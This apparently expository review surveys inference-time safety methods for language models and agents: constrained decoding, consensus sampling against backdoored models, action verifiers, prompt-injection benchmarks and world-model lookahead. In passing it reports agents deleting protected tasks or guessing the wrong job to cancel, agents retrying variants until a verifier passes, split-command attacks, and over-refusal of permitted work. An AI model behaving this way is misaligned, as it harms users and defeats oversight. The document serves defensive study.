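The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.999, so the budget update is almost plain subtraction. Once the budget reaches zero, the response gets an infinite penalty however helpful it is. This makes the constraint part of the score, so standard methods for unconstrained decision problems apply. The best next sentence can also depend on how much of the budget earlier sentences used.

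InferenceGuard builds the response in blocks with a beam search, which extends several drafts in parallel and keeps only the best:

1. The model writes 128 continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The system gives a large penalty to any continuation that has used up its budget or seems likely to.
3. It keeps the best quarter and extends those, until the responses are complete or reach 128 tokens.
4. If every continuation fails, it draws a new set and bars the tokens that the failed ones used at the same positions. If the new set fails too, it continues with that set anyway.

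Because of the last step, InferenceGuard always returns a response, even one that is over budget.

Judging half-finished text is difficult. Chittepu and colleagues found that methods which steer a model token by token made Llama less helpful than it was without any search. One reason was that some of them scored fragments with a reward model trained on complete responses. The most successful of these methods instead learned to predict the final score from the text so far. InferenceGuard similarly uses a "critic", a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the language model's internal activations as input. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the finished response will be. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but it requires training the critic and having access to the activations, which commercial APIs don't normally provide.

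Ji and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters, one without safety training (Alpaca-7B) and one with it (Beaver-7B-v3). The table shows the share of responses that stayed within the budget.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| Best-of-200, weighted sum | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Best-of-200, budget for each response | 60.07% | 97.76% |
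| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 100% |

The two best-of-200 rows show why the average cost can mislead. On both models, the weighted sum gave a lower average cost than the budget (−0.72 against 0.67 on Alpaca-7B), but fewer of its responses stayed within the limit. It lowered the cost of responses that were already safe, which reduced the average without bringing the over-budget responses within the limit. However, Ji and colleagues set the weighted sum's $\lambda$ by hand, and a calculated value might have done better.

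Working in blocks alone doesn't explain InferenceGuard's advantage on Alpaca-7B. An ordinary beam search with the same block length, number of continuations and budget for each response kept only 58.89% of responses within the limit, no better than best-of-200. Ji and colleagues point out that ordinary beam search doesn't use its earlier mistakes, whereas InferenceGuard uses them to steer its second attempt at a block. The search was slow, taking 71 seconds per response with the critic, compared with 1.1 seconds for the base model alone. The 100% result also depended on fine-tuning, because Beaver-7B-v3 stayed within the budget three quarters of the time without any search.

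In the paper's title, "almost surely safe" means safe with probability one. A response that breaks the budget carries an infinite penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty must give such responses a probability of zero. This guarantee assumes that the cost model is right about what is harmful, that the language model can always complete a response within the budget, and that the search finds the best policy.

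The actual system uses a large finite penalty, a sample of continuations and a critic that can be wrong, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. On Alpaca-7B, about 9% of responses still exceeded the budget. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so later text can't restore budget already used. In the experiments, the cost model's average scores were often below zero, so the system may not meet this condition either.

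Ji and colleagues used one cost model to define the budget, train the critic, steer the search and count the safe responses. The 100% therefore shows that the search satisfied the cost model, and it would not reflect any harm that the model overlooked. A high safety score also doesn't guarantee good answers. One rival method, which used the cost model to steer Beaver-7B-v3 token by token, kept 98.4% of responses within the budget, but its average reward was 0.01, compared with 10.27 for InferenceGuard, and several of its published samples are barely grammatical. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work, so the results provide little evidence about how well the search works against users who try to get around the safeguards.

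### Choosing from a list with a safe default

Companies that use a model through an API can't usually train a critic on its activations. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, propose a method that needs only a list of candidates and a safe fallback, such as a refusal. It compares each candidate with the fallback, giving a gain in helpfulness $M_i$ and an extra risk $\Delta_i$. A small optimisation problem then assigns each candidate a probability $\pi_i$:

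$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i \le T.$$

The system draws the response using the probabilities, which add up to one. If no response improves on the fallback within the risk cap $T$, the system returns the fallback. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the rule from a game in which the model must commit to a strategy before it has information on whether the user means harm.

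For the blocked drain, the refusal can serve as the fallback. The toxic mixture then has $M = 7$ and $\Delta = 5$, while the baking-soda reply has $M = 5$ and $\Delta = 1$. With a cap of 2 on the average extra risk, the best solution returns the baking-soda reply to 75% of users and the toxic mixture to the other 25%, for an average of exactly 2. A hard filter with the same limit would never return the toxic mixture. The system can instead always return the candidate with the highest probability, which here is the baking-soda reply. In general, though, that candidate's own extra risk may exceed the cap.

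Nguyen and Tran-Thanh see the averaging as an advantage because it lets the system use a borderline candidate that a filter would reject. This helps if the scorer was wrong to call the candidate risky, but if it was right, the system gives a harmful reply and offsets it in the average with a safe one.

This trade is easier because the method scores risk as the logarithm of the estimated probability of harm, so an extremely safe reply lowers the average score a lot. Suppose the fallback has a 1% chance of being harmful, one candidate has a 50% chance and another has a 0.01% chance. An even mix of the two candidates has a lower average log score than the fallback, so it would pass with a cap of zero even though its actual chance of harm is about 25%.

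The system can score a reply by asking the model itself whether the reply is helpful and whether it is harmful, then comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This requires an API that returns token probabilities, but a separate classifier can supply the scores instead. If no risk score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, lowering the cap on average risk by $2\varepsilon$ keeps the true average within the original cap. The factor of two accounts for possible errors in both the candidate's and the fallback's scores.

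Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested five models on four benchmarks, and Safety Game did best in 14 of the 20 combinations. One benchmark has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made replies that people had labelled as harmful or safe. When Llama-2-7B scored the replies, Safety Game's expected rate of harmful replies was 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best rival. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 41.5%, worse than every rival, probably because that model judged risk poorly.

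Those competing methods were ranking rules designed to find correct answers, so beating them on safety isn't very informative. The comparison with a hard filter is more relevant. Safety Game and the filter used the same risk scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that Safety Game picked a safe reply for 419 of the 440 requests, while the best filter did so for only 338. But in their detailed results, the strictest filter picked a safe reply for 392 requests and had a lower expected rate of harmful replies than Safety Game (10.9% versus 15.5%).

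With a tighter cap, Safety Game picked 436 safe replies and its harmful rate fell to 1.1%. Choosing the reply that Llama Guard rated safest also gave 436 safe replies. Safety Game's refusals were somewhat more informative at its main setting, but these results don't show that it is safer than a strict filter.

### Agreement between models

All of these methods need a score for harm, but some harms aren't visible in the output. A long program can contain a security hole that is practically impossible to find by reading the code, and an image can carry a hidden message without looking any different. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* therefore compares how probable the same output is under several models instead of scoring harm. It assumes that some of the models are safe, but doesn't require anyone to know which.

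Suppose there are $k$ models, and a developer believes that at least $s$ of them are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it and looks up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$. With those probabilities sorted from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, it accepts $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)},$$

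which is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects $y$, it tries again, and it abstains after $R$ failed rounds.

For example, suppose three models can each write one of three programs. Models 1 and 2 are safe, but someone has tampered with model 3 so that it usually writes a program with a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. The developer sets $s = 2$.

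| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program X | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Ordinary program Y | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Program with backdoor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 3% |

For program X, the two smallest probabilities average 0.225 and all three average 0.35, a ratio of 64%. For the backdoored program, the two smallest average 0.01 and all three average about 0.31, a ratio of 3%. Picking a model at random would return the backdoored program 31% of the time. Consensus sampling with four rounds returns it 2.0% of the time and abstains 8.8% of the time.

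The chance of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, which is 4 × 1%, or 4%, in the example. The chance of drawing $y$ is also the denominator of the acceptance rule, so the two cancel. The chance that a given round returns $y$ is therefore the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models assign to $y$. This can't be more than the average over the safe models, whatever the tampered model does, and $R$ rounds multiply it by at most $R$.

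The guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe", including harms that nobody has thought of yet. But it is only relative to the safest models in the system, so if all the models are likely to write something harmful, the algorithm can return it. The paper points out that some jailbreaks work on many models at once, which makes the method better suited to backdoors. An attacker would need to plant the same backdoor in more than $k - s$ of the models.

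The algorithm is only useful if the safe models overlap, which means that they give a reasonable probability to the same outputs. In the example, a round returns something 45.5% of the time. This is the sum of the averages of the two smallest probabilities for each program, and the paper calls it $Z$. The chance of abstaining is then

$$(1 - Z)^R,$$

which falls quickly as $R$ grows, provided that $Z$ isn't tiny. For three models of which two are safe, an overlap of 0.2 between the safe ones is enough to keep abstention below $0.9^R$.

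Long texts rarely have that much overlap. If a second model typically assigns each token of the first model's response 90% of the probability the first model did, it assigns a 200-token response less than a billionth of the first model's probability. Two safe models can therefore assign very different probabilities to almost every long response just because they favor different wording. Short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, are more promising.

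If the models' possible outputs don't overlap, the algorithm has to abstain to keep its guarantee, because it can't distinguish an unusually good answer from a safe model and a harmful answer from a backdoored one. Using a more capable model doesn't solve this, since the algorithm has no more reason to trust an excellent answer that no other model would have written.

The paper tests the idea on images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources drew ordinary images from Janus-Pro-7B, an image-generating model, and a third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in the picture. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one round and on none when allowed four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two ordinary sources were the same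 model and therefore overlapped completely, whereas separately developed models would overlap much less.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling impractical, and it introduces a variant that always answers. The variant runs the same $R$ rounds but stores each rejected output along with its chance of acceptance. If every round fails, it takes the stored outputs with the highest chances of acceptance, up to $s$ of them. It then adds up the $k - s$ largest probabilities that the models assign to each one and returns the output with the highest total.

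The guarantee is now that the risk is at most $R$ times the average for the safe models, as before, plus an extra term equal to $(1-Z)^R$ times the chance that the final step picks something unsafe. To make this term negligible, the paper assumes that a majority of the models are safe, that they overlap at least a little, and that $R$ is large enough that the final step is very rare.

When the final step isn't rare, it can undo much of the protection. Suppose that in the three-model example the algorithm has rejected program X once and the backdoored program three times. The final step compares the highest probability that any model gives each program. This is 0.60 for program X and 0.90 for the backdoored program, so the algorithm returns the backdoored program. With four rounds, the overall risk in the example rises from 2.0% to more than 5%.

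The final step was common in the paper's tests. Plain consensus sampling abstained in about 72% of runs even when most of the models were safe, and the variant has to answer in such cases. The main result is an average "safe rate" of 77% for the variant and 13% for plain consensus sampling. But the safe rate is the share of runs that ended with a response from a safe model, so an abstention lowers it as much as an unsafe response does.

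The result reverses if we count only responses from unsafe models. With a safe majority, plain consensus sampling returned such a response in about 8% of runs, and the variant in about 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, the rates were about 16% and 32%. The unsafe models were simulated, and a response from one isn't necessarily harmful. Still, the variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* returned roughly twice as many responses from attacker-controlled models, along with many more usable answers.

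## How can an agent choose a safer action before it acts?

An agent chooses an action at every step, and each action changes the situation for the next choice. Developers can put a verifier between the model and the harness. The model proposes one or more tool calls, and the verifier evaluates them given the task so far. The system then executes one, prompts the model for another, or stops.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can allow a plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back to the agent for revision. It checks the planned tool calls against nine fixed rules, scans their arguments for sensitive content such as passwords and private file paths, and adds a risk score from a small statistical model. It always blocks a plan with two critical violations. If there is only one, it blocks the plan when the risk score is high and otherwise asks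 the user. On 128 synthetic plans, it separated safe from unsafe ones well, with an F1 score of 0.949 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But it chose the right one of the four responses only 64% of the time, compared with 37% when it used the rules without the risk score.

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default for its individual and team subscribers, usually has the agent try another action when the verifier blocks one. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. Most false alarms therefore lead to one retry. Althoubi defends cautious checks on the same grounds, arguing that an agent can recover from a wrongful refusal by trying again but may not be able to recover from a harmful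 action.

### What the verifier needs to see

An ordinary command can be wrong for the task, and a verifier that sees only the command has no basis for rejecting it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A verifier would need the request to establish that the user authorised one cancellation, and the history to establish that the agent guessed which job was meant. It would also need the agent's permissions to judge how much harm a wrong guess could do, since the job might have belonged to someone else.

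More context can also make a verifier worse. Auto mode's verifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The explanations could lead the verifier to accept a bad action, and the outputs could contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic included both, the verifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's instructions. When the verifier was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

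But this verifier can't use facts that appear only in tool outputs. In the spa-booking task from *SEAM*, it would receive the booking but not the page that shows the client is pregnant. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a verifier that looks for such facts itself. It writes safety questions about the task, then uses tools to gather evidence on them. This detected unsafe behaviour better than a model that only read the record.

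*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to any action that changes something. Before acting, the agent writes down what it expects to happen and what might be wrong, then looks for evidence against the action. With this method, agents completed 84.7% of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, which was 14.9 percentage points more than with the best alternative. This result measures whether agents completed tasks correctly, not whether they acted safely, but checking whether anyone still uses "old_runs" would help with both. If the request is ambiguous, the agent will have the same doubt about every new action it proposes, and the paper suggests treating that as a sign to ask the user.

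### Several candidates, or one candidate and some criticism

A system can draw several actions from the same context and choose among them, or it can draw one, tell the agent what is wrong with it and draw again. Parallel candidates all have the same chance $p$ of being unsafe, whereas criticism is meant to lower $p$ for the next draw. This difference matters most when the agent has misunderstood something and every candidate deletes "old_runs". The comment "you haven't checked whether anyone needs these files" might then lead to a safer proposal. Tang and colleagues' verifier worked this way. However, the rounds must run one after another, and an agent that knows the objection can look for a version of the same action that gets past it.

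Parallel selection works on a user's own machine because the system executes only the chosen action. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) tested it on 89 command-line tasks. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and a stronger model picked one. With eight candidates, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 55.2%. For the larger K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight.

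Instructing the selector to pick the action most likely to make real progress had no clear effect on safety. On 36 of the harder tasks, a judge model checked the agents' trajectories for risky actions. The share of trajectories containing a risky action fell from 10% to 3% for Qwen and rose from 3% to 4% for K2-Horizon, but neither change was statistically significant. To improve safety, a selector probably has to check for harm explicitly.

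*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing a safer action before an agent acts. It is aimed at agents that cause damage by pursuing a goal too hard. In one test, a user asked an agent to delete all tasks with "Test" in the title from a to-do list. One task was protected, so the agent tried to change its status to delete it anyway. In the LCO system, the model first writes safety constraints for the job. At each step it samples up to five actions, and further prompts combine the good ones and rewrite the poor ones. GPT-4o then picks the action that best balances safety and effectiveness, or halts the agent if every candidate breaks the constraints.

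The tests used four models, all now old, and simulated tools. The plain agents behaved unsafely in 22 to 33% of tasks, and agents with the full system in 4 to 7%. Agents that judged their own action and regenerated it if they thought it unsafe behaved unsafely in 7 to 17% of tasks. Their helpfulness scores also fell sharply, from 6.2–7.6 to 4.2–4.6, while the full system kept scores close to the original ones. The full system also had the written constraints and GPT-4o as an outside judge, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from sampling actions in parallel instead of regenerating them.

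A test with different numbers of initial candidates shows more clearly what the search adds. The plain agent behaved unsafely in 18.8% of tasks. With the constraints, the judge and a single initial candidate, the rate was 8.6%. It was 4.4% with three candidates and 4.3% with five. These percentages fit a test of about 70 tasks, which would mean 13, 6, 3 and 3 unsafe runs. Most of the improvement came with a single initial candidate, and adding more prevented about three further incidents. Even that difference may be noise, because the same full system with GPT-4 had an unsafe rate of 7.0% in the main comparison and 0.7% in a separate test of its parts.

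### Stopping the task or explaining the problem

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a filter from the effect of feedback more clearly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to judge each tool call before execution. The verifier reads the user's request, the history, the proposed call and the descriptions of the available tools. It then writes a short analysis and classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to a prompt injection, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The agent's weights don't change, but the method still requires training because the verifier was trained with reinforcement learning.

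An untrained verifier can be very sensitive to unsafe actions but hard to use because it also flags many safe ones. Mou and colleagues tested verifiers on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in tool outputs. GPT-4o flagged every unsafe step, but its overall accuracy of 56% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. The trained verifier caught 89% of the unsafe steps and, by the same calculation, flagged about 7% of the safe ones. Many verifiers treated harmless tool calls as dangerous once a hostile instruction appeared anywhere in the history. *StepGuard* (2026) addresses this kind of imbalance by giving more weight in training to whichever group of actions, safe or unsafe, the verifier currently judges less accurately.

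Mou and colleagues then used their verifier in two systems. One ended the task whenever the verifier flagged a call. The other gave the agent the verifier's analysis and let it choose a different action. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent. A second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, puts the hostile instructions either in the user's prompt or in a tool's output.

| Test | Measure | Plain agent | Stop the task | Give feedback |
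|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeed | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| | User tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| Agent Security Bench, in prompt | Attacks that succeed | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| | User tasks completed | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| Agent Security Bench, in tool output | Attacks that succeed | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| | User tasks completed | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

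The filter provides nearly all of the protection against attacks, and the feedback lets the agent continue the user's task. Neither system chooses among parallel candidates, so none of this gain comes from that kind of search. The comparison is slightly flawed because the system that stops the task also screened inputs with another filter. The benefit to ordinary work also depends on the agent. With Qwen2.5-14B on AgentDojo, feedback only brought task completion back to the plain agent's level of about 43%, compared with 36% when the system stopped the task.

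Attacks succeeded less often when the verifier explained its safety rating. When tool outputs contained hostile instructions, 86.5% of attacks succeeded against a plain Qwen2.5-14B agent. That fell to 26% when the agent received only the verifier's rating, and to 7% when it received the full analysis. An "unsafe" rating alone does little more than prompt the agent to sample another action, so the explanation clearly helps. But 26% is still high for an agent with an accurate verifier. Perhaps the agent sometimes ignored the rating, a weakness that Mou and colleagues acknowledge, or kept proposing variants until one passed. For actions that can't be undone, it seems safer to give the agent the explanation, block execution until a proposal passes, and limit the number of attempts.

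### Changing the odds of each action

Some environments give the agent a list of candidate actions. In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text-based games, the player reads a scene and picks from such a list. The benchmark labels the actions for harms such as killing, deception and the pursuit of power. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it to test policy shaping, a method that adjusts a trained agent's choices at test time. They did this with agents trained by reinforcement learning purely to score points, one for each of ten games, rather than with chatbots that use tools.

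For each kind of harm, a small classifier estimates how likely each offered action is to involve it. The system turns these estimates into probabilities that favour harmless actions, and mixes them with the agent's own:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

Suppose the agent would attack a guard with probability 0.70, bribe him with probability 0.20 and walk away with probability 0.10, while a classifier for violence gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities become 0.375, 0.325 and 0.30, so attacking is still the most likely choice. Unlike a filter, this method can rule out an action only if $\alpha$ is 1, and the agent's own preferences then have no effect.

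The study's most useful evidence on search versus fine-tuning is its comparison with a training-time method. In that method, "shaped" agents learned the games with a penalty for actions that a classifier labelled harmful, and each agent targeted one kind of harm. The table gives points as a share of those available, and harms relative to random play, which counts as 100. For the shaped agents, the rows for all violations and all power-seeking are averages, while the row for intended harm shows the agent that targeted it.

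| | Points only | Shaped, α = 0.5 | Shaped, α = 1 | Trained with penalty | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 27.7% | 12.0% |
| All ethical violations | 162 | 100 | 95 | 106 | 100 |
| All power-seeking | 164 | 96 | 88 | 106 | 100 |
| Intended harm | 172 | 75 | 47 | 114 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method behaves more ethically than the agent trained with a penalty. These figures support that, but the differences in total violations are small and the shaped agent loses about half its points. Training with the penalty lowered the score by only two percentage points. One likely reason is that training lets an agent discover whole routes through a game that score well without much harm. Shaping changes one choice at a time, while the agent still makes its estimates as if it will go on acting as it did before shaping.

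The shaped agent at $\alpha = 0.5$ also resembles random play in its total violations and, to a lesser extent, in its score. Some of the general improvement may come from the agent playing less well, so mixing in random choices would be a good control. The targeted results are more convincing, since intended harm fell to less than half the random level when the classifier had full control.

Shaping is easy to adjust without retraining, so it can make an agent less safe as well as safer. Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers' preferences and applied them to the agent trained with a penalty. This brought its violations for deception, killing and intended harm close to those of the agent trained only for points. Even when shaping reduced killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to increase, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to violence.

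### Refusing work that the user has permitted

An agent that refuses everything that looks dangerous will score well on most safety tests. To find out whether agents respond to appearances or to what is actually allowed, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, wrote tasks in groups of four that share the same tools and workflow. For the disk-space agent, such a group might be:

- deleting temporary files, which looks harmless and is permitted
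- wiping a folder called "production_backups" that its owner has retired and approved for deletion, which looks risky but is permitted
- "tidying" a folder that turns out to belong to another team, which looks routine but is forbidden
- destroying a colleague's files out of spite, which is openly harmful.

The middle two tasks are the most informative, because the agent has to find and use evidence about permission. Yang and colleagues ran 17 combinations of model and harness on 1,000 such groups with simulated tools. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4%. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but avoided unsafe actions in only 66.4% of the forbidden ones. The harness also affected results. In OpenClaw,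 which pushes the model to keep acting until the job is done, GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the risky-looking permitted tasks and was no less safe on the forbidden ones.

Blocking more actions can't make an overly cautious agent less cautious, so Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before it acts. The model redirects reasoning that is leading to a forbidden action, and steers it toward continuing when the agent is about to refuse permitted work. The unchanged agent then generates one new action from the corrected reasoning.

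Across ten combinations of model and harness, completion of permitted tasks that look risky rose by 18.2 percentage points on average, and safety on forbidden tasks that look routine rose by 5.4 points. The next table compares the module with other methods on four models. Each cell gives completion of the permitted tasks, then safety on the forbidden ones. GuardAgent writes a program that checks tool calls, and Thought-Aligner is an earlier reasoning editor trained for safety.

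| Agent's model | Plain agent | GuardAgent | Thought-Aligner | Untrained rewriter | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 18.2 / 99.9 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 36.4 / 98.9 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 26.0 / 94.6 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 26.8 / 91.9 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

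GuardAgent, the filter, made all four agents safer but left two of them noticeably less useful. The untrained rewriter helped every agent complete more permitted work, but with GPT-5.5 it also let through many more forbidden actions. Only the trained rewriter improved completion for all four models without making them less safe on forbidden tasks. The gain therefore comes from revised reasoning and from fine-tuning a helper model. The system never compares candidates, so the result doesn't show whether search would help.

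The averages also don't show that GPT-5.5's safety score over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5% with the module. Its score on the routine-looking forbidden tasks didn't change, so the drop must have come from the other three kinds. The scores are somewhat uncertain, because a model graded each run from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a pass. Human graders were within one point of the model for 91% of helpfulness scores and 97% of safety scores, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

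### Harm spread over several steps

All of these methods judge the next action, but some harms come from a combination of actions. An agent might read a file of customer records for a good reason, then leak them by pasting them into a routine email. On multi-step cases like this, the F1 score of Hossain and colleagues' monitor dropped to 0.500. A version that tracks earlier turns did better, but only on 120 sessions the researchers wrote themselves. *PASTABench* (2026) identifies the same weakness in existing verifiers, which typically process each decision independently.

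An attacker can exploit this. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a user who splits a destructive command across several helper functions in different turns, then has the agent combine them. The last request looks harmless unless the verifier tracks what the functions do. The paper's defence condenses evidence from the whole trajectory into a signal that influences the model while it writes its next action, so the agent may never propose the dangerous step.

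Claude Code's verifier covers some of these cases by judging what a command will do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the verifier evaluates the script, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. Delegation creates a further gap because when an agent gives work to a second agent, its instructions take the place of a user's message, so the second agent's actions all look authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's full list of actions before the results come back.

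Small risks at each step also add up over a long task. *G-CARB* (2026) keeps a ledger of possible harm across the whole task, covering privacy, money, irreversible actions, social actions and security, and sets a budget for the total. Drawing more candidates at each step can't replace this ledger, because a verifier that finds nothing wrong with any single step will approve every step, even if their combined risk is too high.

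## How can an agent search ahead when actions cannot be undone?

Tree search tries an action, looks at where it leads, and backs up to try another if the result is poor. A chess program can do this because it considers moves without playing them. But if an agent sends an email or deletes files to see what happens, any harm occurs before the search can score the result.

When actions cannot be undone, an agent can search in a copy of the environment. The owner of a single laptop may be able to make one, but a company can't easily duplicate its mail, customer records and cloud services for every branch of a search. The alternative is a world model, which predicts what an action would do without carrying it out. A check without prediction can stop a visibly dangerous command, but a world model might also catch one that looks harmless and causes trouble later.

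### Searching real web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, gave an early demonstration that tree search helps agents on realistic websites. They used best-first search, which keeps a list of states it could explore and always takes the most promising one next:

1. The search takes the top state from the list, and a value function scores it.
2. If the score is high enough, or the search has examined 20 states, the agent goes to the best state found so far.
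3. Otherwise the model samples 20 possible next actions, and the system keeps the five most common.
4. The system carries out each of the five and adds the resulting states to the list. Their priority is the score of the page they came from.

GPT-4o served as the value function. Using the task and screenshots of the pages visited, it scored the agent's progress as 1 (succeeded), 0.5 (on the way to success) or 0 (failing). The system averaged 20 such scores.

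When GPT-4o was also the agent, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related WebArena. On a sample of 200 tasks, success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a budget of five states and 37.0% with a budget of 20. Choosing among complete trajectories, without returning to earlier states, levelled off at about 30%. Search with a perfect value function would have reached 43.5%, so scoring errors reduced the gain from search. The models are now old, but the method's main limitation doesn't depend on the model.

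To return to an earlier state, the system reset the whole website and replayed the actions that had led there. The browser's back button wasn't good enough because it could lose typed text or the position on the page. Resetting works on a benchmark's private copy of a shop, but an agent can't reset a real shop to undo an order.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a classifier to keep the search away from destructive actions and building safety rules into the value function. But their value function scores a page only after the agent has reached it, so a bad order would get a low score only after the agent had placed it. Even with a check before each action, a search that avoids every destructive action can't explore what follows one. The disk-space agent has to delete something eventually, and it would have to choose what to delete without lookahead.

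### Predicting delayed harm

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that lookahead might prevent. A user asks an agent to set up a project that needs a different version of Python from the one on the computer. The agent could install that version in a separate environment, but nobody has told it to, so it changes the version that the whole system uses. The project now runs, but package managers and other services that relied on the old version later stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system. A verifier that judges only the immediate effect would probably approve the change as a routine upgrade.

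Their system, SafePred, uses a language model as the world model and works as follows:

1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the world model receives a text description of the screen, the task, the current plan, up to seven earlier steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts how the screen will change immediately, and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any obstacles that the agent couldn't reverse.
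3. The world model lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score $r(a)$.
4. The system keeps the candidates whose risk is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.7 in the published examples. The agent executes one of them.
5. If no candidate passes, the world model explains the problem and suggests alternatives. The agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

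The algorithm doesn't specify what happens when the attempts run out. Abstention would be the natural choice for actions that can't be undone.

The long-term prediction briefly describes likely effects rather than simulating each later step. Chen and colleagues argue that step-by-step predictions become unreliable because pages change and an attacker can intervene at any point. SafePred therefore looks ahead from one action at a time and doesn't build a search tree.

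In one test, an agent had written a script that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt, which would probably fail and could leave a credential in a log. SafePred blocked the action and advised the agent to let the user enter the password. The agent then waited.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, which covers prompt injections and agents' own mistakes on a computer, and on WASP, which plants injections in web pages. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The baselines were a general safety prompt, a prompt listing all the policies, and HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against the policies and gives feedback but doesn't predict consequences. SafePred and HarmonyGuard both used Qwen3-Max for their checks.

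| Method | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The paper's "over 97.6%" safety figure refers to these two compliance rates, the lower of which is exactly 97.6%. The utility gain of up to 21.4% is SafePred's percentage-point lead over HarmonyGuard in the share of WASP tasks completed.

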